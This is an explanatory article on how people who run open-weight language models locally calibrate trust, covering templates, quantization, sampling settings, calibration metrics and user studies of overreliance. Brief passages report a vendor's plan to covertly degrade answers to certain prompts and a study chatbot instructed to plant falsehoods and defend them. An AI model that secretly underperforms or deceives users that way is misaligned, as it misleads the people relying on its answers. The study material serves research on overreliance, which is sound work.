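# Trust calibration among people who run language models on their own hardware

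## What does a person take over by running a language model themselves?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which fragment should come next. Training sets the numbers behind those estimates, called parameters or weights, and a modern model has billions of them. Most people use a model through a hosted chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, where the company that trained the model runs it on its own computers. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, with or without the training data and code. A self-hosted, or local, model is one that someone runs from those weights on hardware they or their organisation control. The hosted version is the same or a related model offered as a service.

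Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's reliability at a given task. Researchers have studied it far more among users of hosted chatbots than among people who run models themselves. Vendors and software makers document most of what people take over when they run a model themselves, so this is easier to establish than how well their trust is calibrated.

### One question to a hosted chatbot

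Suppose a person types the potassium reading from a blood test into Claude's web, desktop or mobile app and asks whether it is dangerous. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, starts every conversation in these apps with a system prompt, a set of instructions that shapes the model's behaviour. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, this prompt supplies current information and encourages factual, objective discussion, and the company revises it periodically. Anthropic publishes only one version for each current model, used in some chats with web search off. A person who asks about potassium with search on cannot look up the instructions the model received.

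The next layer is moderation, separate software that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. Anthropic runs its June 2026 model, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous biology. When a classifier flags a request, the request goes to a less capable model. At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. It narrowed the rules on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related reroutings in the company's tests and lists interpreting lab results as one everyday use that would benefit. So the potassium question might have gone to the weaker model in July and to Fable in September, even if the user changed nothing. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no rerouting in more than 95% of Fable sessions.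 Users see a notice when a request is rerouted.

The vendor can also vary what a given customer gets when the model writes its answer. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk (*Safety overview*, 2026). A question about potassium is unlikely to trigger this, but two accounts can face different limits on the same model.

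The vendor may check the answer again before returning it. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, alongside human reviewers. The vendor also keeps a record. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, which summarizes Anthropic's safety documentation, lists 30 days of data retention as a condition of using Fable. The vendor also decides when the service changes. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which kept their names.

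A vendor's customer chooses the question and perhaps a model from a menu. The vendor makes the other choices, and some of them are hard to see. When Fable 5 appeared, Anthropic planned to subtly degrade its answers to prompts that seemed aimed at building rival models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recorded the outcry. Anthropic later replaced that measure with rerouting to another model, according to its revised documentation.

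### The same question on a local machine

If the same person puts the question to gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, they must first choose a file. A build is a downloadable copy of a model in a particular file format and numerical precision, and a popular model exists in many builds. Quantization, which means storing the weights at lower precision, makes the file small enough for ordinary machines. At 16 bits each, the 20.9 billion weights of gpt-oss-20b would fill about 42 gigabytes. OpenAI stored most of them at 4.25 bits, which shrinks the file to under 14 gigabytes and lets the model run in 16 gigabytes of memory. These figures come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025); a model card is the page published with a model that describes its origin, tests, limits and licence. OpenAI chose the precision itself and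 used it during the last stage of training. For many other models, a third party quantizes the weights after training, and one has to measure how much accuracy remains.

Running the model file requires an inference engine, the software that generates text from the weights. Common engines include llama.cpp, Ollama and vLLM. An engine needs a value for every setting, including those the user doesn't know about. Google's *CLI Configuration* lists where the company's engine for local models looks for each value, in order: the command the user typed, the configuration for that model, the general configuration, the defaults embedded in the model's own files, and the engine's built-in values. A person who types only a question leaves these choices to whoever packaged the model or wrote the engine.

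A model reads a single run of text, so a pattern called the chat template turns the conversation into the exact text the model was trained to read. *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*, from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, gives an example. Three short messages about buying shoes become one string, with special markers around each turn and a last marker that opens the turn the model is to write. If the pattern differs from the one used in training, the usual result is "severe, silent performance degradation", according to Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*. The silence is a problem because the person asking about potassium still gets an answer and sees no error message.

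Normally the developer writes the template and the application applies it. According to LM Studio's *Prompt Template*, LM Studio, a desktop application for local models, configures the template from the model file and lets the user override it. When people import a model into Ollama themselves, the software by default sends their words to the model verbatim. This suits a model that only continues text, but it leaves a chat model without its markers. Ollama's *Template* makes the user responsible for correct formatting in that case. For gpt-oss, the software should also remove the model's reasoning from earlier turns, and OpenAI describes proper deployment as "critical" to getting the best from the models.

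Sampling settings come next. They govern how the engine picks each fragment from the model's estimates, and the best known is temperature, written *T*. If the model gives fragment *i* the score *z*, the engine picks it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A lower temperature makes the engine more likely to pick the fragment with the highest score. Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* lists a default of 0.8. For Mistral Small 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, LM Studio's *mistral-small-4* lists 0.15. If two fragments' scores differ by one, the engine is about three and a half times as likely to pick the higher one at 0.8, and nearly 800 times as likely at 0.15. According to LM Studio's instructions for publishers, whoever packages a model for LM Studio can "bake in" such values.

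The context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, is another such setting. Ollama lists a default of 2,048 tokens (fragments of text), though OpenAI built gpt-oss to handle 131,072. At the lower setting, if the person pastes in a long medical history, part of it will not reach the model.

The last thing a person takes over is the interface. *Open WebUI* (Baek, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a free interface that keeps all conversations on the user's own machine, can work entirely offline, and offers controls for temperature and preset prompts. It can also send questions to a hosted model through an API, a vendor's connection for other people's software, so someone using local software may not be using a local model. The API also does not reproduce the vendor's own app. Anthropic, for example, does not apply its system prompt updates to the API.

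When a person runs a language model on their own hardware, nothing checks the question or the answer unless somebody adds a check. OpenAI warns that in some contexts developers and enterprises will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections around its hosted models.

| Step | Who decides in a hosted chatbot | Who decides on a local machine |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The vendor | The model's developer, the application's maker or the user; sometimes nobody |
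| Checks on input and output | The vendor | The user, who has to install them |
| Weights and precision | The vendor | The developer trains the model, the maker of the build sets the precision, the user picks the build |
| Chat template | The vendor | The developer writes it, the application applies it, the user can replace it |
| Sampling settings | Mostly the vendor | The user, or else the defaults of the packager or engine |
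| Record of the conversation | The vendor | The user, through the interface |
| Updates | The vendor | The user |

### Guardrails inside the download

A local model may lack some of a hosted model's guardrails, but it keeps much of its caution, which is in the weights. In the last stage of training, OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of requests and to resist attempts to get round the refusals. Anyone who downloads the models gets the effects of that training. How well those effects hold once the user controls everything around the model is a separate question.

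The same training teaches the model to give system messages priority over developer messages, and developer messages priority over the user's. In ChatGPT, OpenAI writes the system messages. Someone who runs the model locally can write them instead, and so can give instructions with more authority than any customer of the hosted service has.

That position may also already contain text when the user first runs the model. In a worked example in IBM's *granite-4.0-h-tiny*, which documents one of its open-weight Granite models, the user asks only for the name and location of a research laboratory, but the text that reaches the model begins with an instruction to be "professional, accurate, and safe". The same example in IBM's *Granite-4.1-8B* has no such instruction. IBM's *Prompt engineering* says the Granite 4.0 template has no default system prompt, which contradicts the first example. Perhaps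 IBM changed the template between writing those two pages. A user who had read only one of them could be wrong about whether their own copy has a default system prompt.

Mistral Small 4's default settings depend on who distributes it. LM Studio supplies the model with a long system prompt that directs it to admit when it lacks information and to avoid making anything up. In a copy of the template that a user uploaded to Hugging Face, *mistral-small-4 / chat_template.jinja*, the default system message is blank. Reasoning is set to high by default in LM Studio and off by default in the template, so two people running Mistral Small 4 may be using rather different assistants. Mistral AI ships the system prompt for another of its models, *Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512*, as a separate text file beside the weights. The model's file list shows that Mistral AI revised the prompt about a month after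 the main upload, so people who downloaded it before then and never updated it still have the old wording.

Some of these inherited prompts are plainly out of place. LM Studio's prompt for Mistral Small 4 identifies the model as the engine of Le Chat, Mistral's hosted assistant. The third-party programming library *chat-prompts 0.35.2*, published on docs.rs, has a default message for gpt-oss that begins "You are ChatGPT" and gives the current date as 6 August 2025. If a local model's output identifies it as ChatGPT, it may only be repeating a line like this. The same library sets reasoning to medium, whereas OpenAI reported its main results at high. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-20b without tools solved 91.7% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition at high and 72.1% at medium.

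Local users can at least inspect a model's template and settings, which a vendor's customers usually can't do. In Ollama, one command prints the file that contains them.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

The usual terms for discussing how much the person with the blood test should believe the model come from research on autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which for a language model means acting on its output.

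People's actions often don match how much they trust a machine. Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to action, and other factors also affect the action. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to switch it on or because using it isn't worth the effort. A patient may doubt a local model's account of a potassium reading but act on it anyway because the clinic is closed. Asking people how much they trust a model is therefore a poor substitute for watching what they do with its answers.

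Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's reliability, and it becomes overreliance when the person acts on it. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. People can also trust a system less than its abilities justify, which Lee and See call distrust and later writers often call undertrust. For example, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

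A person's average level of trust can be about right and still be of little use. Lee and See therefore add resolution, meaning how finely trust follows differences in capability, and specificity, meaning whether trust is tied to particular functions and times. Someone with high functional specificity might trust a model to reword a letter but not to interpret a blood test. Temporal specificity, meaning that trust changes when capability does, looks especially hard for self-hosting users, because a new build, a different template or a changed default can alter what the model does while its name and interface stay the same. Customers of hosted services also face unannounced changes, but they did not make them and cannot be expected to find them.

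Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) applied this framework to language models in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. They surveyed 192 people about ChatGPT, so their evidence concerns a hosted service. One respondent trusted answers completely when mistakes were acceptable, but only 70 to 80% when the answers had to be correct. This habit is sensible, but it mixes how worthwhile it is to check an answer with how often the model is right, which Lee and See keep separate. Higher stakes affect only the value of checking.

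The person with the blood test could base their trust on the three sources of information that Lee and See name: how a system has performed, how it works and what its designers meant it for. OpenAI reports that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, nearly matches the company's hosted o3 model on HealthBench, a test built from realistic health conversations. But this person is running gpt-oss-20b, which scored 42.5% at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 57.6% for the larger model. To learn how the system works, they can inspect the template and settings if they know where to look. Its purpose is the clearest of the three, because OpenAI states that neither model is intended for diagnosis or treatment.

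Calibration also has a second meaning, which concerns the model alone. Machine-learning researchers call a model calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The common measure is expected calibration error. One sorts *n* answers into *M* groups by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages those differences, weighting each group by its size:

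$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *Bₘ* is the set of answers in group *m*, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 22 are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 points in the first group and 5 in the second, so the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

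A low calibration error does not guarantee well-placed trust. This imaginary model was right 70 times in 100. If it had given every answer a confidence of 70%, its calibration error would have been zero, but the figures would not have helped the user tell which 30 answers to doubt. The user may also never see the confidence figures, or may ignore them. Conversely, someone who has tested a badly calibrated model on their own work can know how far to trust it.

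### A hundred answers

In the same invented example, the model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and the user decides whether to act on each one.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| Answer is wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |

Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, which here is 24 of 30, or 80%. Underreliance is the share of right answers that the user rejects, which here is 4 of 70, or about 6%. The user's judgement helped only a little, since 66 of the 90 accepted answers are right, or 73%, compared with 70% if the user had accepted everything.

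Those rates describe behaviour. To measure trust, one has to ask the user how many answers in a hundred they expect to be right. If they say 90 and the model gets 70 right, trust exceeds accuracy by 20 points. If the user then replaces the model file with a smaller build of the same model that gets only 60 right, the gap grows to 30 points, although the user's trust hasn't changed.

If the user's habits also stay the same, they will still accept 80% of the wrong answers, so their overreliance rate won't change. But the number of wrong answers they act on will rise from 24 to 32, because there are now 40 wrong answers instead of 30.

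## How do people who run models locally decide which ones to trust?

A person who asks gpt-oss-20b about a blood test on their home computer and says they trust the model could mean several things. They may mean that their results stay on their own machine, that OpenAI, the publisher, released a safe file and reported the model's benchmark scores honestly, or that what the model wrote about their potassium is correct.

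Evidence for one of these beliefs often doesn't support another. Keeping the computer offline keeps the blood test private but doesn't reduce the model's mistakes. An honest publisher can still release a weak model, and the application running a strong model can still send conversations elsewhere.

### What local users look for

The largest study of local users concerns r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run and modify open-weight models. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic, then picked 134 (124 elsewhere in the paper) of the most discussed posts on relevant topics. One researcher read these threads and labelled the recurring themes. The team discussed the work regularly, but no second person labelled the threads independently.

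Members mostly wrote about what they could do with a model and who controlled it. In the threads on openness and adoption, the researcher applied the tinkering label 284 times, the privacy label 129 times and the performance label 23 times. These counts depend on which threads the team picked, so they are only a rough guide to members' priorities. Opinion was split almost evenly on whether open models performed better or worse than proprietary ones.

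Members also wanted reliability, by which they usually meant consistency. One early ChatGPT user complained that OpenAI's updates "broke my workflows countless times", so that prompts that had mostly worked began to produce wrong results or none. Another member got wildly different outputs from a vendor's API for the same prompt. A local copy appeals to these people because nobody else can change it. But a model that never changes can keep making the same mistake, so consistency doesn't guarantee correct answers.

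Many members reject vendors' safety filters as paternalistic and prefer "uncensored" versions, which other users have retrained to refuse less. One compared a filtered model to a knife too dull to cut. One member argued that removing the filters also makes a model reason better. That claim is about accuracy, not just control, and the comment that Lee and colleagues quote doesn't include a test of it.

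Members were fairly relaxed about publishers. They assumed that Meta released its Llama models for commercial reasons and didn't mind, as long as the releases continued. They were more careful about where a file came from. One was willing to trust files from Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub, but not "a random torrent". In two of the sampled threads, members discussed malicious files in GGUF, a common format for local models.

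These are the views of enthusiasts. Reddit's users tend to be young and male, and people who only read the forum do not appear in the sample. Choosing the most discussed posts also favours subjects that people argue about. Someone who just installed LM Studio on a colleague's suggestion may have different concerns.

### How they test a build

Forum members often share quantized builds without any standard test of their quality, so a user who downloads a 4-bit build can't be sure how it compares with the original. Lee and colleagues call this an "evaluation gap," and members have several ways of filling it.

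The simplest way to decide is to try the model on one's own prompts. Members did this with models that had done well on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and reported where the models failed. Such a test matches the user's own work, but it usually has only a few questions, and other people can't easily repeat it.

Members also pool results. When one person compared several quantized builds, others added scores of their own, and together they covered 8-bit, 6-bit, 5-bit and 4-bit versions. One contributor ran a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 410 computer science questions and reported 268 right answers, or 65.4%. If one treats the questions as a random sample, the standard error of that score is

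$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.654 \times 0.346}{410}} \approx 0.023$$

The usual 95% margin is about twice that, or between four and five percentage points either way, so a rival build that scored 63% might be just as good. Comparing the two builds question by question would narrow the margin, but only if everything else stayed the same. This contributor used LM Studio and the original poster used Ollama, so a difference between their scores could have come from the software.

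People also check claims about models by arguing over them in public. When someone posted impressive benchmark results, experienced members asked whether the poster had picked tasks that suited the model. The poster usually responded by running more tests or releasing an improved version. These arguments can expose errors that a lone user would miss, although they don't always identify the cause. One commenter was sure that a bug had affected a result, "Either in your benchmark, or in the loader, or in the quantization code."

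However, pooled testing seems fairly rare. In the threads about building and testing, the researcher labelled 101 instances of members sharing personal experience and only four of members adding data to someone else's results. People outside the forum can still take these accounts seriously. In 2023, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that he trusted only two evaluations of language models, one of which was the r/LocalLLaMA comments section.

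### Peers, rankings and published scores

Computer scientists rely on what others tell them too. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight researchers about leaderboards, which rank models by benchmark scores or by people's votes. They recruited through the University of Waterloo and did not select people who run models locally, so the interviews are only indirect evidence about those who do. Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and one of the seven put the share at 90%. One participant said they trusted peers most, then third-party companies, then the vendor.

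Seven also relied heavily on trying models themselves. Several settled for one that was good enough and kept using it from project to project.

Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight interviewees distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough filter. By their own tally, however, five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards, and only three described using one to narrow their choice. The interviewers showed everyone examples, so some of them probably distrusted rankings they had never used. The paradox in the paper's title may describe only three or four of the eight.

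The distrust has some basis. One participant mentioned Meta's release of Llama 4, an open-weight model. The version Meta entered in Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote on models' answers, was tuned for chat and differed substantially from the one it released. Anyone who downloaded Llama 4 because of its ranking got a model that those voters had not judged.

Recommendations from peers may also not apply to a local user's own setup. A friend who recommends gpt-oss-20b may be running a different build, chat template and sampling settings. The advice is much more useful if the friend also names the model file and the software.

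Some local users try to reproduce a publisher's scores. In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 662 discussion threads from the Hugging Face pages of 38 popular models. Half of the threads were about text models and half about models that also handle images or sound. Only 12 threads concerned benchmarks, and in about half of those, people had trouble reproducing a reported score. One user got 66.64 instead of the expected 68.4. A gap that small could come from the prompt format or the settings, so it doesn't show that the publisher misreported anything. Another user accused Alibaba of fitting a Qwen model so closely to coding and mathematics that its general knowledge had suffered, which is a complaint about what the benchmarks leave out.

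Most people on these pages wanted help getting a model to work. Liu and colleagues assigned 397 labels to usability, which includes getting access to a model and installing it, and 40 to reliability. Even the reliability label mostly covers crashes and garbled or empty output. Users complained about the quality of otherwise normal output in only seven threads about text models. This is weak evidence that users don't worry about wrong answers, because people visit these pages with problems they have noticed, and a wrong answer that reads well can go unnoticed.

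### How they judge the answers

Two small studies asked people to assess the output of a local model. *Usability Evaluation of the Local Large Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku in Finland, was the first. In it, Kivimäki (2025) had six people use Meta's Llama3-8B, which ran offline on a home computer through Ollama and Open WebUI. The participants were aged 28 to 75 and included a cardiac nurse, a special education teacher and a retired gerontologist. Together they asked 40 questions, 16 of them follow-ups, and rated each answer on a five-point scale from false to true.

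They rated 17 answers true, 12 mainly true, one mainly false and seven false, and gave three a neutral score. Leaving out the neutral ones and counting "mainly true" as three quarters right, Kivimäki calculated the model's accuracy as 70.9%. With only 37 scored answers, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. One false answer described the former Finnish president Urho Kekkonen as an accomplished ski jumper, when he had competed in the high jump. The model corrected this in its next answer, but only after the participant had brought up the high jump.

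This correction depended on someone who already knew the answer. Kivimäki had asked for questions whose answers could be marked right or wrong, and participants generally knew the answers or could look them up. That is a sensible way to measure accuracy, but it doesn't measure trust, because no one had to decide whether to believe an answer they couldn't check.

The second study used gpt-oss-20b. *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models* (Ngo, Nguyen Van and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChatQDA, an on-device tool for researchers who don't want to send confidential interviews to an outside company. It helps with open coding, which means picking out passages from a transcript and labelling what they are about. Four researchers took part, two of them novices. Each coded a five-page transcript by hand, spent an hour coding it again with ChatQDA, then filled in a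 questionnaire and gave an interview.

Participants' trust in ChatQDA averaged 3 out of 5, and Ngo and colleagues call it "conditional trust". Participants found the tool acceptable for extracting passages, though one estimated that it was only 50 to 60% accurate and said a researcher still had to review the results. They trusted its labels less, so their trust was functionally specific in Lee and See's terms. In one case the tool found eight passages but produced ten labels, although it normally gave each passage one label. Participants also noticed that small changes to the instructions changed the results.

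These participants were also well placed to notice mistakes, since they had just coded the same transcript themselves. A researcher who gives ChatQDA an interview they haven't read closely would find mistakes harder to notice. The percentages are participants' impressions, because Ngo and colleagues did not score the output. With four participants, a one-point change in one person's rating moves the average by a quarter of a point.

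### Does privacy make an answer more believable?

Someone who trusts a local model with their secrets might also come to trust its answers. Lee and See argue that people base trust partly on what a system is for, and a private assistant may seem to serve its owner's interests. Kivimäki argues that the control people have over a local model could be a starting point for trusting AI more generally. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

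The closest test involves a hosted service. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 526 students and employees at a German university that had introduced its own chatbot. The university had designed the interface, but the default model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which ChatGPT also used at the time. It ran in a Microsoft data centre in Sweden. The 116 people who regularly used both the university's chatbot and ChatGPT trusted the university's more and had fewer privacy concerns about it. They also reported noticing fewer hallucinations (made-up statements) from it. The results were the same among the 68 who had never switched from the default model.

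This pattern is consistent with confidence about privacy spilling over into confidence about accuracy, but other explanations fit it too. The university's chatbot carried the university's logo, and its chat window had no warning about mistakes. It also ran at a temperature of 0 and had a different system prompt from ChatGPT. People used ChatGPT more often to look up information, which gave them more chances to catch a false statement. Hannig and colleagues measured everything in one survey, so they can't tell which of these differences mattered.

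The study tested one explanation, that people were extending their trust in the university to its chatbot. If so, the chatbot's advantage over ChatGPT should have been larger among people who trusted the university more. The study found no significant evidence of this. People also did not report checking one chatbot's answers significantly more than the other's, although the three questions about checking did not form a very consistent measure. The difference in trust may therefore not have affected how much people relied on each chatbot.

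Among people unfamiliar with local models, the effect might even be the opposite. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support to imagine chatbots with various privacy controls, and each person rated four of the nine controls. The odds of a higher rating for willingness to use the chatbot were about a quarter as high for an option to process everything locally as for an option to delete conversations. For how protected people felt, the odds were about a third as high. These figures compare one control with another, so they don't mean that local processing put people off outright.

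Many participants did not understand what local processing was. One thought it meant continuing a conversation on another device. Some who understood it expected a less capable model, and one worried that without the cloud it "wouldn't be so smart". Kwesi and colleagues studied imagined products, and only 4% of the people who saw the local option said they had used one in an emotional conversation.

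People who have used local models seem to judge privacy and accuracy separately. Members of r/LocalLLaMA praised the privacy of their models but complained that they generally lagged behind proprietary ones. The four ChatQDA users had doubts about both. Although the tool ran on the device, their concern about data collection averaged 3.75 out of 5. One user accepted that open models might protect data better in theory, but pointed out that a model could contain malicious code.

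That worry links trust in a publisher to trust in privacy, for which there is rather more evidence. Kivimäki cites Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores it on the user's computer. Microsoft said it had no access to the screenshots, but some people doubted that the processing was local. If people distrust the company, its promise that data stays on the machine may not reassure them.

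None of these studies shows that privacy makes local users believe more wrong answers. Almost all of them recorded opinions, whereas researchers who run experiments on overreliance count the wrong answers people accept. Researchers could do the same here by giving two groups the same answers, telling only one group that the model was running on the computer in front of them, and comparing how many wrong answers each group accepted.

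Privacy concerns can also expose people to errors without changing what they believe, by affecting which questions they ask a local model. One member of r/LocalLLaMA kept local models for sensitive matters and used services like ChatGPT for quick answers to unimportant questions. Another described using a model to help therapy patients talk through their problems, and it had to run locally to protect their privacy. If the local model is weaker, it gets the questions where a mistake could do the most harm.

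## Do people trust language models more than their accuracy warrants?

In experiments, people often overestimate how reliable a language model's answers are, and they are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Surveys and records of real conversations are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because nobody checked whether the answers were correct. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who used hosted chatbots or judged answers that researchers had prepared, so it applies to people who run their own models only where the same causes affect them.

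### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that answers from three models were right. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that ranges from school subjects to professional exams. A small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

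The team also recorded the probability that each model assigned to its answer, a figure chatbots don't normally display. People's estimates had a much larger calibration error than the models' own. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly due to overconfidence. People often gave high ratings to answers that were much less likely to be right than the ratings implied.

To measure how well people separated right answers from wrong ones, the team used a statistic called the area under the curve, or AUC. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random, and let *c* be the confidence that someone expressed in each. Then

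$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Someone who guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations averaged about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78, so it held useful information about likely mistakes that readers could not get from the text. The invented user in the first section, who accepted 66 of 70 right answers and 24 of 30 wrong ones, would score 0.57 if ties count as half.

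In a second experiment, the team varied the wording and length of the explanations. Long explanations made people more confident than short ones did, but no better at spotting mistakes.

These results probably exaggerate how much people overtrust models in daily life. The team picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63% of them right. All three models are also old, and someone who expects more from a newer one will often be correct. These objections apply less to the AUC, because it doesn't depend directly on the share of right answers.

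Accepting the model's answers was also sensible for these participants, who did so 82% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases. Someone who knows little about a subject and can't check the answers may do best to accept them all, which would give them an overreliance rate of 100%.

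People also overestimate how well they do with a model's help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to work on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. On average they solved 13 but thought they had solved 16.5. They had predicted 16 before they started, so working through the problems did not correct their overestimate. ChatGPT did help, since they scored about three points higher than an earlier group who had worked without AI.

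Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes the published version of this research, which had about 500 participants and offered extra pay for accurate self-assessment. ChatGPT users still overestimated their scores, and most rarely sent more than one prompt per question.

### Confident wording and planted errors

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured reliance directly by letting people choose between relying on a model and looking the answer up. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers per language and gave each person 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in French, German or Japanese. Each question came with only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". When the opening expressed strong certainty, people relied on the model about 65% of the time.

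Separately, the team measured how often strongly worded answers to MMLU questions were wrong. They tested GPT-4o and two open-weight Llama 3.1 models. The smaller Llama model has 8 billion parameters and suits an ordinary home computer. The team multiplied the two rates and called the result overreliance risk.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded openings that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
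| Strongly worded GPT-4o answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Strongly worded Llama 3.1 8B answers that were wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

In English, confidently worded answers from the small Llama model were more than three times as likely to be wrong as those from GPT-4o. The Llama models' confident answers were also no more accurate than their hesitant ones. Someone who has learned from a hosted chatbot to trust confident wording will be misled by a model like this.

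The risk figures are projections. Participants never saw a complete answer, so they couldn't notice when one looked wrong, and the two rates come from different sets of questions. The team also had to prompt the models to express certainty or doubt, which the models rarely do otherwise. Ordinary answers are no safer, because people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones.

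The German figure for Llama looks doubtful. The model got only 23% of all the German questions right, and random guessing among four options would give 25%. A problem with the translation or the format may explain this better than a lack of knowledge does.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 participants from two universities do three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The participants ranked survival equipment for someone stranded on the moon or in a desert, summarized a science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, 11 altered facts about the article and 20 falsehoods about Copenhagen, and to defend them if challenged. For the article and the trip, they measured overreliance as the share of these errors that remained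 in a participant's finished work.

The researchers also logged clicks, scrolling and copying. In the trip task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot pasted five or six passages a minute, often whole paragraphs. People who relied on it less pasted one to three a minute, sometimes edited them afterwards, and were more likely to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot.

Nine people in the survival task paused over the chatbot's ranking, but took their doubts back to the chatbot that had made the error. They typed follow-up questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and then adopted its ranking anyway. One heavy user reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me".

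The study is better evidence of how people come to accept errors than of how often they do, because its set-up encouraged reliance. Participants had 15 minutes per task and were told to use the chatbot, which never admitted a mistake. The behavioural patterns are also tentative, because the researchers had software sort the logs into 154 groups and then interpreted the 18 that stood out.

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) reports more underreliance than overreliance among students who used ChatGPT while answering quiz questions. Students ignored a correct suggestion and got the question wrong in 46 cases (14.6%), and followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in 13 (4.1%). However, these counts depend on how often ChatGPT was right. If it was right most of the time, students had many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and they may have accepted nearly every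 wrong suggestion they saw.

### Surveys and real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied people using hosted chatbots for their own purposes. They collected 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, and had a language model classify the messages. In 368,644 pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. The user questioned or disputed it in 28.7% of these and carried on in the rest.

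People did not necessarily accept the other 71% blindly. Some will have known that the answer was right, and others may have checked it elsewhere, since the records don't include web searches or clicks on sources. The data also leave out any answer that the user didn't reply to. But some of the checks were weak. Biswas and Lin count "Are you sure?" as a check, which only asks the same model again.

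About 32% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, implying that someone had already checked the claims, but only 1.3% contained a written-out web address. The saved records may have lost some links that users saw on screen. A local model without a search tool can't look anything up, so a phrase like "studies show" in its output gives the user no source to check.

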